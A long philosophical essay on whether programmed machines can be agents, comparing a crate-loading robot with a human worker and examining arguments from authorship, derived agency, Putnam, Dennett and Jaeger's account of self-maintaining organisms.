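# Programmed machines and agents who write their own decision criteria: a difference in kind or of degree?

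## The robot, the worker and what is being compared

An agent, in the broadest philosophical sense, is a being that can act. People plainly qualify and stones do not, but programmed machines are hard to classify. A machine can sort, steer, refuse and make exceptions, often with the same results as a person doing the same job, but somebody else wrote the instructions that determine what it does. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that the machine is therefore not an agent. Others reply that people also take most of their rules from elsewhere, and that person and machine differ only in where a rule came from or in how far each can revise it. The dispute affects whom to blame when a machine causes harm, though much of it depends on an older question about what makes a decision somebody's own.

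Suppose a robot and a worker load crates in the same warehouse, and both follow the rule "load every crate on schedule, except crates that leak". This rule is a decision criterion, which can be any rule, goal, ranking of outcomes or learned disposition that determines which option a system takes. The clause "except crates that leak" is an exception rule, which marks where the general rule stops applying. A programmer wrote the robot's exception before the robot reached the warehouse. The worker started with only the general rule and adopted the exception after a leaking crate burned a colleague.

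| Crate | Robot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Due now, dry | Loads it | Loads it |
| Due now, leaking | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Not yet due, dry | Waits | Waits |
| Not yet due, leaking | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Nobody watching the loading bay could tell from these four cases whether the robot or the worker had chosen the exception. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon reports a similar example from Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, and her co-authors. A traffic light and a traffic officer perform the same task, but Johnson and her co-authors hold that the two are not morally the same.

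### Four differences behind the same conduct

If the robot and the worker differ, the difference must lie behind the conduct in the table or in cases the table doesn't cover. They could differ in at least four ways: origin, fixity, endorsement and reach. Origin is who wrote the criterion. Fixity is whether the criterion can change. The robot will keep its leak clause until someone edits the program, while the worker might drop hers if the warehouse switched to harmless cargo. Endorsement means accepting a criterion on reflection as one to act on. The worker can point to the burn as her reason, while the robot's program contains the clause without a reason. Reach concerns how each handles crates that nobody had in mind, such as one that is dry but hissing.

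In the example all four seem to favour the worker, which makes them easy to confuse, but they do not always go together. A new employee who reads the leak rule in a safety manual and thinks it sensible endorses a criterion that she did not write. The first worker might be so shaken by the accident that she could never again load a leaking crate, even one full of water, and then she would have chosen a criterion that she cannot change. A robot could keep a record of damaged cargo and add the leak clause to its own program without accepting the clause for any reason. And someone who has written a rule may be as unsure as anyone else what to do with the hissing crate.

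In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes an analysis by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who rates a system's autonomy on three axes: how far its own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than from an outside designer, and how far the system can reflect on them and selectively modify them. The first two axes bear on origin, while the third combines fixity with something close to endorsement. Each axis is a matter of degree, so on Boden's account autonomy is too. The crate robot scores close to zero on all three. A robot that learned about leaks from its own damage records would score higher on the first axis, but perhaps not on the others.

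Wheeler finds the scheme useful but incomplete. In his view, full autonomy requires an agent to work out a plan for its life by itself and to change that plan in response to evidence, and Boden's axes do not settle what would make a plan the agent's own. The argument against the robot depends mostly on this idea of ownership.

### The argument from authorship

Authorship here means having written, chosen or adopted a criterion oneself, wholly or in part. With that term the argument runs as follows.

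1. An agent acts on decision criteria that it has authored.
2. The worker authored her exception.
3. Someone else, the programmer, authored the robot's criteria.
4. A system that acts only on criteria authored by someone else executes that person's decision and makes none of its own.
5. So the worker is an agent and the robot is not.
6. No increase in any capacity that the two share would change this.
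7. So they differ in kind.

The best-known earlier version of Premise 1 is Kant's. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) contrasts two uses of the word "autonomy". Engineers mean that a machine can choose a suitable action without human guidance, and they take for granted a fixed goal or utility function (a function that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes) by which to judge the action. A self-driving car, for example, has the fixed goal of travelling safely and efficiently from one place to another. Philosophers mean the capacity to "give oneself the law", in Kant's phrase, which is to decide one's own goal or principle. Totschnig argues that an agent lacks this stronger kind of autonomy if its goal is "predetermined and immutable". That phrase combines where a goal comes from with whether it can change, but a predetermined goal may still be changeable.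 Totschnig, who gives the clearest statement of the premise, also thinks that a machine could one day satisfy it, because an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might come to change its final goal.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a blunter version of the whole argument. It denies that AI systems have any meaningful agency, arguing that their "intentions" come from outside and that they behave deterministically. Determinism is a separate objection, because a robot that consulted a random number before handling each crate would not be deterministic but still would have written no more of its own decision criteria.

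The usual reference for premise 4 is the philosopher Susan Wolf's android, a mere vehicle for its programmer's plans. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* examines this example. On Wolf's view, the worker has original agency and the robot has at most derived agency, which a thing is said to have only because its maker's purposes work through it.

Each premise has its own opponents:

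| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents author their criteria | Simple forms of agency require no authorship. Structural accounts of autonomy look only at how an agent's attitudes now fit together, whoever put them there. |
| 2. The worker authored hers | Genes, upbringing and employers supply most human criteria, and it is unclear what "adopting" one adds. |
| 3. Someone else authored the robot's | Some programs change their own rules, and some AI systems acquire criteria in training that no programmer wrote down. |
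| 4. The robot executes another's decision | For a crate that the programmer never imagined, there may be no decision of the programmer's to execute. |
| 6. No shared capacity closes the gap | Authorship may consist of capacities, such as reflection and revision, that come in degrees. |

The example already raises a problem for premise 2. The worker chose the exception, but the general rule, to load every crate on schedule, came from her employer. If agency requires authorship of *all* one's criteria, she fails the test along with the robot. If partial authorship is enough, the robot that added its own leak clause arguably passes. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, call this sort of reply the standard objection to the inference "programmed, hence not free", because DNA, upbringing and environment shape human beings too. They accept the point and look for a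 better argument, one that depends on how a character came about and not merely on the fact that something outside determined it.

### Kind, degree and origin

The conclusion refers to a difference in kind, a phrase that writers on this subject often leave undefined. Adler distinguished differences in kind from differences in degree in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), while comparing people with other animals. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a larger and a smaller triangle. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough to establish a difference in kind, and further ones only make us surer of it. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree.

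Adler then split differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. He called the difference between ice, water and vapour superficial. They seem to differ in kind, since we can walk on one, swim in another and inhale the third, but differences of degree in the motion of the same molecules explain this. A radical difference has no underlying difference of degree that causes it. Adler declined to give an example from the rest of nature, because he was fairly confident that someone would find a hidden difference of degree beneath any he chose. Even the human intellect, which he believed to be unique, would differ only superficially if neurology could explain its workings by differences of degree.

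The argument from authorship requires something close to what Adler calls a radical difference, one that no increase in a shared capacity would remove. A superficial difference, such as that between ice and water, is not enough, because sufficient heat turns ice into water.

Authorship is hard to place here because it can mean two things. The first is a historical fact about who wrote the rule. In this sense authorship passes the test too easily, because no improvement to the robot will change who wrote its exception. But most differences of origin make no difference to what a thing is or can do. If a locksmith cut one key and the owner of the door cut an identical one, both keys open the door. The proponent therefore still has to show that this difference of origin matters to agency. The second meaning is the exercise of a capacity to notice a harm, weigh it and amend a rule in response.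 That would plainly matter to agency, but it comes in degrees, so the gap between robot and worker might be no more radical than the gap between ice and water.

The same distinction explains a pattern that Hakli and Mäkelä notice in the debate. A critic picks some capacity, argues that moral responsibility requires it and points out that robots lack it. Roboticists answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä try to end the exchange by granting the robot every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its values. They then argue that its engineered past could still disqualify it. This argument relies on the historical reading of authorship alone, so it depends entirely on the claim that such a history matters.

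### Minimal agency, autonomous agency and responsibility

So far "agent" has had several meanings, and the argument works better against some than others. Philosophers of action most often tie agency to intentional action, and intentional action to acting for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* adds that this is compatible with more basic kinds of agency, which need no mental representations. One of these is minimal agency, which means pursuing goals by adjusting behaviour to circumstances. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposed three conditions for it, which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) applies to software. The system must be distinct from its environment, it must be able to initiate actions in that environment independently, and goals or norms must guide its behaviour. On a loose reading, the crate robot meets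 all three. A stricter reader could ask whether the schedule is the robot's own norm, and it would then matter again who wrote the schedule.

Computer scientists use the word "agent" even more broadly. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the hierarchy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The lowest level consists of "simple reflex agents" such as the crate robot, which respond to what they currently perceive by following fixed condition-action rules. Higher levels include systems with an internal model of their surroundings and, eventually, systems that deliberate. The levels depend on how a system works internally, regardless of who wrote its rules.

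*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explicitly separates the minimum for being an agent from the authority relationship, such as acting under command. A commanded system can meet that minimum. The argument from authorship therefore fails at premise 1 when applied to this minimal kind of agency, unless its defender simply reserves the word "agent" for something more demanding.

Autonomous agency is more demanding. It means acting on criteria that are one's own, in a sense that each theory has to spell out. Premise 1 is close to true by definition here, so the dispute is about what "own" means. The argument has a real chance on a history-sensitive account, where autonomy depends partly on how the agent acquired a criterion. It has no such chance on a structural account, which considers only how the agent's current attitudes fit together. The plain crate robot would probably fail to be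 autonomous on either account, since it has no attitudes towards its criteria to fit together. But in that case it fails because it doesn't endorse its criteria, and it is irrelevant that a programmer wrote them.

Moral responsibility, being a fit target of praise or blame, is different again. If the robot loads a hissing crate that then explodes, few people would blame the robot, and the obvious explanation is that it doesn't understand injury. That explanation would hold even if the robot had written its own rule. The employee who took her exception from the safety manual is answerable for ignoring a leak, even though she didn't write the manual. A defender can say that she authored the rule by adopting it. But then her responsibility depends on adopting the rule, and the defender would need to explain why a robot could not adopt one too.

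Hakli and Mäkelä separate the question of whether robots are agents from the question of whether they are autonomous and responsible. They note that many philosophical accounts count robots as agents, and they direct their own argument at autonomy and responsibility. *AI Narrative Breakdown*, by contrast, treats conscious decision and responsibility as part of agency, so a machine that lacks either does not count as an agent at all.

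### Tollon's case against free-will autonomy

Tollon would drop the strongest notion of autonomy from the discussion. He is criticizing a 2014 scheme by Johnson and Merel Noorman, which distinguishes three senses in which an artefact can be an agent. It may contribute causally to outcomes together with people, as a search engine does. It may act on someone's behalf, as a trading platform does in place of a stockbroker. Or it may be autonomous. Johnson and Noorman separate the engineer's sense of autonomy, operating without human control, from a moral sense that they reserve for human beings. They hold that people choose freely how to act and can claim "authorship" of their reasons, whereas a machine's actions remain tied to the intentions of its designers and users.

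Tollon accepts the causal and surrogate kinds of agency but objects to both senses of autonomy. His objection to the engineer's sense borrows a point from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. Developers speak as if a system is first prepared with human help and then runs alone. In practice, it hits an error, goes back for repair and runs again, so its intelligence is a joint product of people and machine throughout. This seems the weaker of the two objections, because the worker also goes back for retraining after mistakes, and we still say she works independently in between.

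His case against the moral sense is better. Johnson grounds human autonomy in a non-deterministic freedom of decision, which commits her to libertarianism about free will, the view that determinism would rule out free action and that some human choices escape it. Many philosophers reject that view. Anyone who uses it to divide robots from people must first win one of the longest disputes in metaphysics. If libertarianism is false, the worker lacks this kind of autonomy too, even though nothing about the crates or the programs has changed.

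Tollon also wants to separate autonomy from responsibility, and gives the example of a military drone. A human programs in the target, the drone flies and strikes without further help, and the victims turn out to be civilians. The drone acted autonomously in the weak sense, yet human error is to blame. The case shows that weak autonomy is not sufficient for responsibility, but Johnson could agree with that, because she claims that *moral* autonomy is necessary for it.

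Tollon lists more naturalistic accounts of autonomy to replace free will: acting in accordance with one's aims, governing oneself, and acting free of coercion or manipulation. He leaves others to develop one of them. The choice matters a good deal for the robot. Acting in accordance with one's aims depends on how a system works now, so a machine might do it whatever its past. Freedom from manipulation depends partly on a system's history, so someone who gives up the idea of free will entirely can still object to where the robot's exception came from.

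## The claim that a program only carries out its programmer's decision

The idea behind premise 4 is that a system acting only on someone else's criteria merely executes that person's decision. This idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

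Lovelace wanted to discourage exaggerated ideas of what the engine might discover. But to "originate" something can mean either producing a result that nobody foresaw or having an aim that nobody supplied. A program that computes another million digits of pi produces results that nobody knew, but somebody gave it the task. Much of the later debate goes wrong because people answer a claim about aims with evidence about results, or the reverse.

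By 1960 it was easy to find programs that produced results their programmers had not foreseen. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, cited such programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) as evidence that machines can escape some of their designers' limitations, and warned that people might lose control of them. Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

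Samuel granted that a program might change its subsidiary intentions, change the rules by which it derived them, or even design a more capable machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. He concluded that a machine never acquires a will of its own, however far it elaborates its programmer's wishes. In his view, anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

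Samuel took machine learning into account. He agreed with Wiener that programs can produce unforeseen results, and denied only that these results were evidence of a will. But he inferred from the fact that no step in the process adds a will that the process cannot end in one. An embryo also develops by chemical steps, none of which adds a mind, yet it eventually becomes a person with a mind. Samuel's choice between magic and illusion also leaves out the view that human wills are both real and mechanical in origin, which most of his later opponents hold.

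### Executors and human goals

Samuel's position survives in recent work on machine ethics. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor hopes that robots will one day act *from* ethical principles, with some moral understanding, and not merely in accordance with them. Hunyadi (2019), in *Artificial Moral Agents, Really?*, considers Moor's classification and concludes that the term "artificial moral agent" is illegitimate. People must choose which principles to program, then force them into algorithmic form, and they still face what he regards as the greatest difficulty, the nature of moral reasoning. For Hunyadi, a machine that runs on programmed principles is only their "executor", because whether conduct is moral depends on the grounds on which somebody acts.

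This fits the crate robot, since only the programmer considered the reason for its leak clause. But a new employee who follows the same clause in the safety manual without knowing the reason is also an executor in Hunyadi's sense. She isn't acting on moral grounds when she leaves the crate, but she is still an agent. Hunyadi has identified a condition for acting morally, which is a much stronger condition than premise 4 needs for making a decision.

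In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa focuses on goals. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm, because its designers want people to seek help. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, and it may set itself new goals. Popa counts these new goals as sub-goals, steps towards something the designers chose. She grants the software minimal agency but holds that the goals belong to the people who designed, built and approved it.

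Popa includes human goals because they bear on who is responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", since nobody fully controls or predicts what they do. Popa thinks the gap appears only if we forget what the machine is for. She discusses Matthias's case of a toy robot that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Its designers wanted it to entertain the child, but they also had to respect other norms, such as safety, and should have built and tested it accordingly. They are therefore answerable for the accident even though they didn't foresee it.

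That seems right about the designers, but it counts against the idea that the toy carried out their decision. They wanted safe entertainment, but the criterion the toy had learned did not include safety. They are to blame because the machine lacked something they cared about, or should have cared about. Human goals explain why the toy exists and why we call the collision a malfunction. To explain why it turned left and hit the child, we need to know what it had learned. Popa's thesis is persuasive about explanation and blame, but neither settles who decided that the toy would turn left.

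More strictly, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, arguing that these systems only optimise objectives that other people specified in advance. Popa starts from much the same observation about where goals come from, but concludes that machine agency depends on people. The observation alone cannot support both conclusions, so inferring that machines lack agency from the fact that others set their goals requires a further premise.

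### Berkich's argument from derived agency

Don Berkich, a philosopher at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, tries to supply the connection in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*. He starts with Wolf's android, whose programmer directs it from moment to moment. He objects that it is a remotely operated vehicle, so being angry with it is just being angry with its operator. It is less obvious what to say about a machine whose programmer stores the instructions and walks away, and Berkich uses two cases to address this.

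In the simpler case, a paranoid survivalist called Ted keeps a gun trained on the door of his shack for twenty hours, until he nods off and wakes up frightened. He then rigs strings and pulleys so that the gun fires into the doorway whenever the door opens. If the trap kills the postman, the killing derives wholly from Ted, and he is the one who belongs in a secure psychiatric hospital.

Now suppose that Ted is also a rich and brilliant roboticist. He builds R2D3, a wheeled robot with three guns, sonar sensors and a pair of cameras on a pole. It turns towards anything that moves, looks for a face and compares the face with a database of "friends". It treats anyone without a close enough match as a "foe" and shoots them. The robot also adapts by adding a person's face to the database whenever Ted opens the door and speaks to them in a normal tone, so the regular postman is safe. One day the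 postman falls ill, and R2D3, working as designed, kills the substitute who walks into the yard.

Berkich thinks it would make no more sense to send R2D3 to the hospital than to send the strings and pulleys there. We would scrap the robot to prevent further deaths, not to punish it. He draws the following general argument from this, with the wording slightly simplified here.

1. Necessarily, every agent has original agency.
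2. Necessarily, anything that someone has designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Necessarily, nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine must have someone or something that designed and programmed it.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

The reasoning is valid. Lines 2 and 4 imply that every machine has only derived agency. It follows from line 3 that no machine has original agency, and from line 1 that no machine has agency at all. Line 3 is true by definition. Popa would reject line 1, since she allows a minimal agency that serves other people's goals. Line 2 is the substantial claim, a stronger version of the premise about executing another's decision.

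### What Ted's robots show

The two cases give line 2 less support than they seem to. Berkich asks who should go to the psychiatric hospital, which is a question about responsibility. Suppose Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers and the dog had killed the substitute postman. We would still lock Ted up, and we might destroy the dog to prevent another death, again without punishing it. Yet a dog has agency of its own in any ordinary sense, since it chases things that nobody wants it to chase. So the verdict on R2D3 is consistent with the robot being an agent that is not responsible.

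Like the crate robot, R2D3 differs from a person in more than its origin. It doesn't understand injury, which alone would explain why we don't blame it. To find out whether design alone removes agency, we would need a machine that matched a person in every relevant capacity and differed only in having a programmer.

Berkich briefly considers such a machine earlier in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*. He thinks it begs the question to assume that a programmed android could pass for a human being in everything it does. But if one could, he says, there would be no reason to treat it differently from people, since whatever makes us think we are responsible agents would be equally true of the android. That is hard to reconcile with line 2. If design and programming *necessarily* leave a thing with only derived agency, the fact that the android was programmed is a decisive reason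 to treat it differently, however well it performs.

Berkich models his use of "derived" on a distinction from the philosophy of language and mind. The marks on a shopping list have derived meaning, because they mean "milk" only through the conventions and intentions of the people who write and read them. A kettle, by contrast, gets its heat from a fire, but the kettle itself is hot and stays hot for a while after the fire goes out. Agency could derive from a designer in either way, and only the shopping-list kind would make it second-hand.

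Suppose that Ted recovers in the night and resolves never to harm anybody, but doesn't get to the off switch in time. R2D3 will still shoot the next stranger, carrying out a decision that Ted has since rejected. A remotely operated vehicle, by contrast, stops when its operator changes his mind. This dependence on the operator's current decision makes it the best example of derived agency, and the programmed machine has already lost it. A defender can reply that R2D3 executes Ted's *past* decision, as a will executes the decision of someone who has died. That is a fair description of R2D3, but it becomes less accurate as more of what a machine does depends on things its maker never considered.

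### Machines from machines, evolved programs and surprises

Berkich anticipates several objections of this kind. One is that some machines are designed by other machines. He answers that their agency is derived two or more times over, and that a longer chain doesn't turn derived agency into original agency. Another is that some machines acquire their algorithms through reward and punishment, or through directed evolution, in which a person sets a standard of success and lets the best variants of a program reproduce. He replies that their agency derives from whoever did the rewarding, punishing or directing.

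The reply about longer chains works if the first link is sound. The other reply proves too much. Parents and teachers reward and punish children for years, and nobody infers that a well-brought-up adult has only agency derived from her parents. Long before computers, shepherds also directed the evolution of sheepdogs to suit human purposes by keeping the puppies that herded well. Berkich's reasoning implies that a sheepdog's agency derives from generations of shepherds, while a wolf's is original. It seems much more natural to say that breeding explains which inclinations the dog has, but that they are still the dog's own.

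He could answer that a child or a puppy already has original agency when the training starts, whereas an untrained program has none. But then reward and directed selection do not make agency derivative. The programs would lack original agency because of something they lacked before training, and he doesn't say in line 2 of his argument what that was.

The remaining objection is that machines can surprise their designers. If R2D3 had unexpectedly spared the substitute postman, we might want to credit the robot with good judgement. Berkich answers that "complicated and adaptive design is nonetheless designed", so only the designer deserves praise for a pleasant surprise. He is right that surprise isn't evidence of agency, since dice can surprise us and a badly made bridge may surprise its engineer. But the designer doesn't always deserve the credit. Samuel deserved praise for writing a program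 that learned draughts, but not for finding the moves that beat him, because he had failed to find them himself.

Berkich himself gives reasons to doubt the argument in *Machine Intentions* (2018), where he sets out the same sceptical intuition and then recommends a "measured response" to it. His main target is a claim by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker about what it takes to form an intention, but he also thinks that sceptics have too narrow an idea of programming. They imagine something like a wind-up toy car that steers by a notched plastic disk, so that whoever cuts the notches fixes the route.

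Berkich then gives the toy an echo-locator and a disk that notches itself in reaction to obstacles, so the route no longer comes from the person who made the disk. If the toy recuts the notches according to whether it is getting nearer to a target, it learns. If it keeps some disks as templates for new ones and throws others away, its disks evolve. He writes that programs that evolve have, strictly speaking, no programmer, and he says nearly the same of programs that write other programs. His real-world example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control chose the destination, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes by their slopes and obstacles.

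If an evolved program has no programmer, line 4 of the argument about original agency is false, because at least one machine runs a program that nobody wrote. Line 2 doesn't apply to that machine, since it covers only things that someone has both designed and programmed. The argument could survive if setting up the evolutionary process counted as programming. But then "executing the programmer's decision" would mean little more than "existing because of something the programmer did", since a person can set up such a process without knowing how the resulting program works or ever having considered the choices it goes on to make.

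The rovers are a middle case. They didn't choose where they were going, so Samuel's description of them would be accurate in that respect. But nobody on Earth decided that a rover should pass to the left of a particular rock. If that was decided at all, it was decided on Mars. A defender of premise 4 can correctly say that the rover's criterion for comparing routes came from engineers, but this shows only that the rover didn't author its criterion, which is premise 3. Someone else could have written the criterion without applying it to the rock.

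### Putnam on records and reprogramming

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had answered several arguments of this type more than half a century before, though about consciousness rather than agency. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagines a robot called Oscar that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws describe both, whatever their bodies are made of. He then considers some popular reasons for denying that Oscar could be conscious.

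According to the phonograph-record argument, a robot only "plays" behaviour as a record plays music, so when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam agrees that this would be true of a robot whose brain was a library of routines, each of which the programmer had imagined in full detail. But that robot could never learn anything its programmer didn't know, so it would not have a human psychology. The robot Oscar, by contrast, might start out as helpless as a baby and grow up among people. If he later invents a joke, his programmer invented the system that made new jokes possible, but not the joke itself.

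Putnam adds that the programmer of such a robot would generally be unable to predict what it would do. A psychologist who knew all the laws of human psychology would still be little better than anyone else at predicting what people do in real situations, and a programmer who had built those laws into Oscar would be in the same position. Putnam argues that nobody had the joke's particular content in mind before Oscar thought of it, so he isn't making the kind of appeal to surprise that Berkich rejects.

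The crate robot, with its single rule and single exception, is close to Putnam's library of routines. A programmer considered leaking crates and decided what should happen to them, and the robot carries out that decision. So the claim is true of some programs, the ones people usually have in mind when they find it obvious, but Berkich's argument works only if it is true of all programs.

Another argument is that a robot has no real character because someone could reprogram it tomorrow to behave in the opposite way. Putnam replies that this again assumes that programmed behaviour must be wholly predictable and cannot be spontaneous. If surgeons altered a criminal's brain so that he became a good citizen but could still learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, they would not have turned him into a monster. And if Oscar really shares our psychology, people can reprogram him only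 as far as they can reprogram a human being.

This reply is a little hasty about ordinary software. Oscar may be as hard to rewrite as we are, but anyone with the password can change the crate robot's leak clause in a minute. The robot and the worker do differ, then, in how fixed their rules are and in who has access to them. But that difference would shrink if brain surgery improved or if the warehouse lost the password, and losing the password wouldn't make the robot the author of its rules.

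Putnam's most general objection is that such arguments rest on two facts about robots: they are artefacts, and they are deterministic physical systems whose makers selected their behaviour in advance. Human beings only happen not to be like this. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated our every utterance, the arguments would show that we were not conscious, which is absurd. The arguments also fail to cover every robot, because some imaginable robots do not have makers who selected their behaviour.

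A headache hurts whatever I find out about my origins, so no discovery about them could show that I had never been conscious. Agency might be different, because some properties do depend on history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. A person who learned that someone had scripted her every sentence might well wonder whether she had ever decided anything, but her doubt would come from the scripting. If she learned only that her remote ancestors came from a laboratory, and that nobody had planned what their descendants would do, it is hard to see why she should doubt that she had chosen her breakfast. So Putnam's objection defeats the inference from "artefact" to "no agency", but it doesn't settle whether an agent still decides when a designer has planned that particular choice in advance.

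Putnam found the arguments that Oscar is conscious just as poor as the arguments against it, and concluded that we must decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. His replies are therefore useful for removing an objection to machine agency, but they give no positive reason to believe in it.

### Dennett's survival robot

Daniel Dennett took the comparison with human beings further with a different robot. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and decides to hibernate until then. She needs a capsule that will protect her and find energy for hundreds of years. A fixed shelter might fail if conditions changed, so she puts the capsule inside a large mobile robot. Because she will be asleep, the robot must look after itself. It has to notice dangers, find fuel, make and revise plans, and deal with similar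 robots that carry other sleepers and compete for the same supplies.

The robot has all its goals because its owner wanted to survive. On Samuel's view they would all be subsidiary to her intention, and on Berkich's the robot would have only derived agency. Dennett was writing about intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, but Berkich models original agency on original intentionality, so the example is relevant to agency too. Dennett then points to Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection shaped our appetites, fears and attachments because they helped genes persist, just as the owner shaped the robot's goals to keep herself alive. If this origin makes the robot's goals merely derived, then ours are derived too.

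Dennett concludes that our intentionality is also derived, and is no worse for being so. Applying this conclusion to agency would mean giving up line 1 of Berkich's argument, since human beings would be agents without original agency. It also answers Samuel, who thought that we must either accept magic or deny that the human will is real. On Dennett's view, a will can be real even though a mechanical process with no will produced it.

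The obvious reply is that natural selection isn't an agent. The sleeper built the robot to serve a purpose, but genes do not want anything and evolution has no plans, so human beings, unlike the robot, have no prior decision to carry out. This is a good reply, because the difference is real. Dennett often writes of "Mother Nature" as if she were a designer with reasons, and a reader who takes that as a mere figure of speech will find the parallel less exact than he makes it sound.

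According to the reply, human purposes are original because no mind designed us, and the robot's are derived because a mind designed it. But two survival robots could be alike in every part even if the sleeper built one and an accident in a scrapyard assembled the other. The reply would make only the scrapyard robot eligible for original agency, although neither robot can do anything that the other can't. The absence of a designer doesn't explain how something comes to have purposes of its own. At most it removes one candidate for being their real owner. A defender of the difference in kind therefore needs to explain what living things have that both robots lack.

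### Organisms that build themselves

Some biologists and philosophers of biology have an account of what makes something an agent in its own right. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that even a bacterium is such an agent and that no algorithm is. He thinks the difference is that a bacterium is "autopoietic", meaning that it continuously makes and assembles its own physical components.

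In a living cell, for example, metabolism makes the building blocks of proteins, membranes and other large molecules. Those molecules take on their working shapes only in a regulated internal environment. The cell maintains that environment by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane, using the membranes and transport proteins that its metabolism supplies. Jaeger describes these mutually dependent parts as constraints, because each one channels chemical reactions that could otherwise have gone differently. When every constraint both depends on and helps to produce at least one other, the system has "organisational closure".

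Closure requires constant work. A cell that stops taking in energy drifts towards chemical equilibrium and dies. The philosopher Hans Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because the organism has some independence from its surroundings but can keep it only by continually acting on them. On Jaeger's account, this gives the cell a basic goal that nobody assigned to it: to go on existing. A bacterium swims towards sugar on its own behalf, whereas an algorithm has nothing comparable at stake. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it years later, and it will work as well as before. Its goals always come from outside, even if they are as general as finding patterns in a huge body of text.

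Formosa and colleagues draw a similar contrast between AI systems and a bacterium that adjusts itself to stay alive. This contrast answers Dennett better than pointing out that evolution has no plans. The scrapyard robot has no designer, but it doesn't make its own parts either, so on Jaeger's view it would lack goals of its own, like the sleeper's robot. The proposed difference is one of kind, since Jaeger insists that agency depends on how a system is organised and that no increase in size, data or computing power will produce it.

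This account doesn't support the argument from authorship. No organism wrote, chose or adopted its metabolic needs. A bacterium, for example, cannot consider whether to want sugar. Jaeger says that living things "set" their own goals, but for a bacterium this can only mean that the goal arises from its structure. A goal can be mine because it belongs to the way I am built or because I settled on it, and Jaeger's theory concerns goals of the first sort. If he is right, the bacterium is an agent that has written none of its criteria, so premise 1 of the argument from authorship is false.

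His account also changes the reason for separating the worker from the robot. Her choice of the exception for leaking crates, with which the comparison began, would make no difference. She would be an agent because her body maintains itself, which was true before she adopted the exception and would still be true if she had taken it from the manual or obeyed it without thinking. The robot would not be an agent even if it had worked out the exception for itself.

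Metabolic needs don't explain much about the exception either. The worker adopted it because a crate burned a colleague, and she might keep it even if it cost her a bonus. People fast for political causes and run into burning buildings. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives and other members of the species, and treats suicide as a tragic exception that has to overcome a strong instinct. This may explain how such conduct is possible, but a cell's need for energy is still far from explaining a person's reasons for following one safety rule and not another. Self-maintenance might be necessary for having any reasons, but it can't be what makes one particular criterion the worker's own, because it is equally present in all her criteria.

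One can also question whether self-manufacture is necessary. A patient on dialysis relies on a machine for part of what her body used to do, yet she decides what to read during treatment as freely as she did before. Jaeger could answer that the rest of her body still maintains itself. But if more and more of it were replaced with manufactured parts, without any change in how she thinks, it isn't obvious that her decisions would at some point stop being hers. They seem to be hers because she can still reason and care about things. Jaeger believes that only a self-making system can really do either, but critics of his view would want an independent argument for that claim.

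### Would a self-maintaining artefact qualify?

A warehouse robot that drives to its charging point when its battery runs low is not self-maintaining in Jaeger's sense, because factories make its motors and battery. A computer simulation of a cell wouldn't qualify either. Programs have long been able to produce patterns that copy themselves, and in some formal systems the operations can redefine the program's own rules. Jaeger accepts that such models can imitate self-production. But they still run on hardware they did not make, whereas a cell's genes and chemistry produce the molecules that read those genes.

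To overcome this, he argues, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to goals that came from within it. Engineers would need a new kind of computer architecture with no clean separation between program and machine, and much more adaptable materials than they have now. Jaeger doubts that anyone will manage this soon, if at all. But he predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. It would then be an artefact, so his theory allows, at least in principle, for something people deliberately made to have goals of its own.

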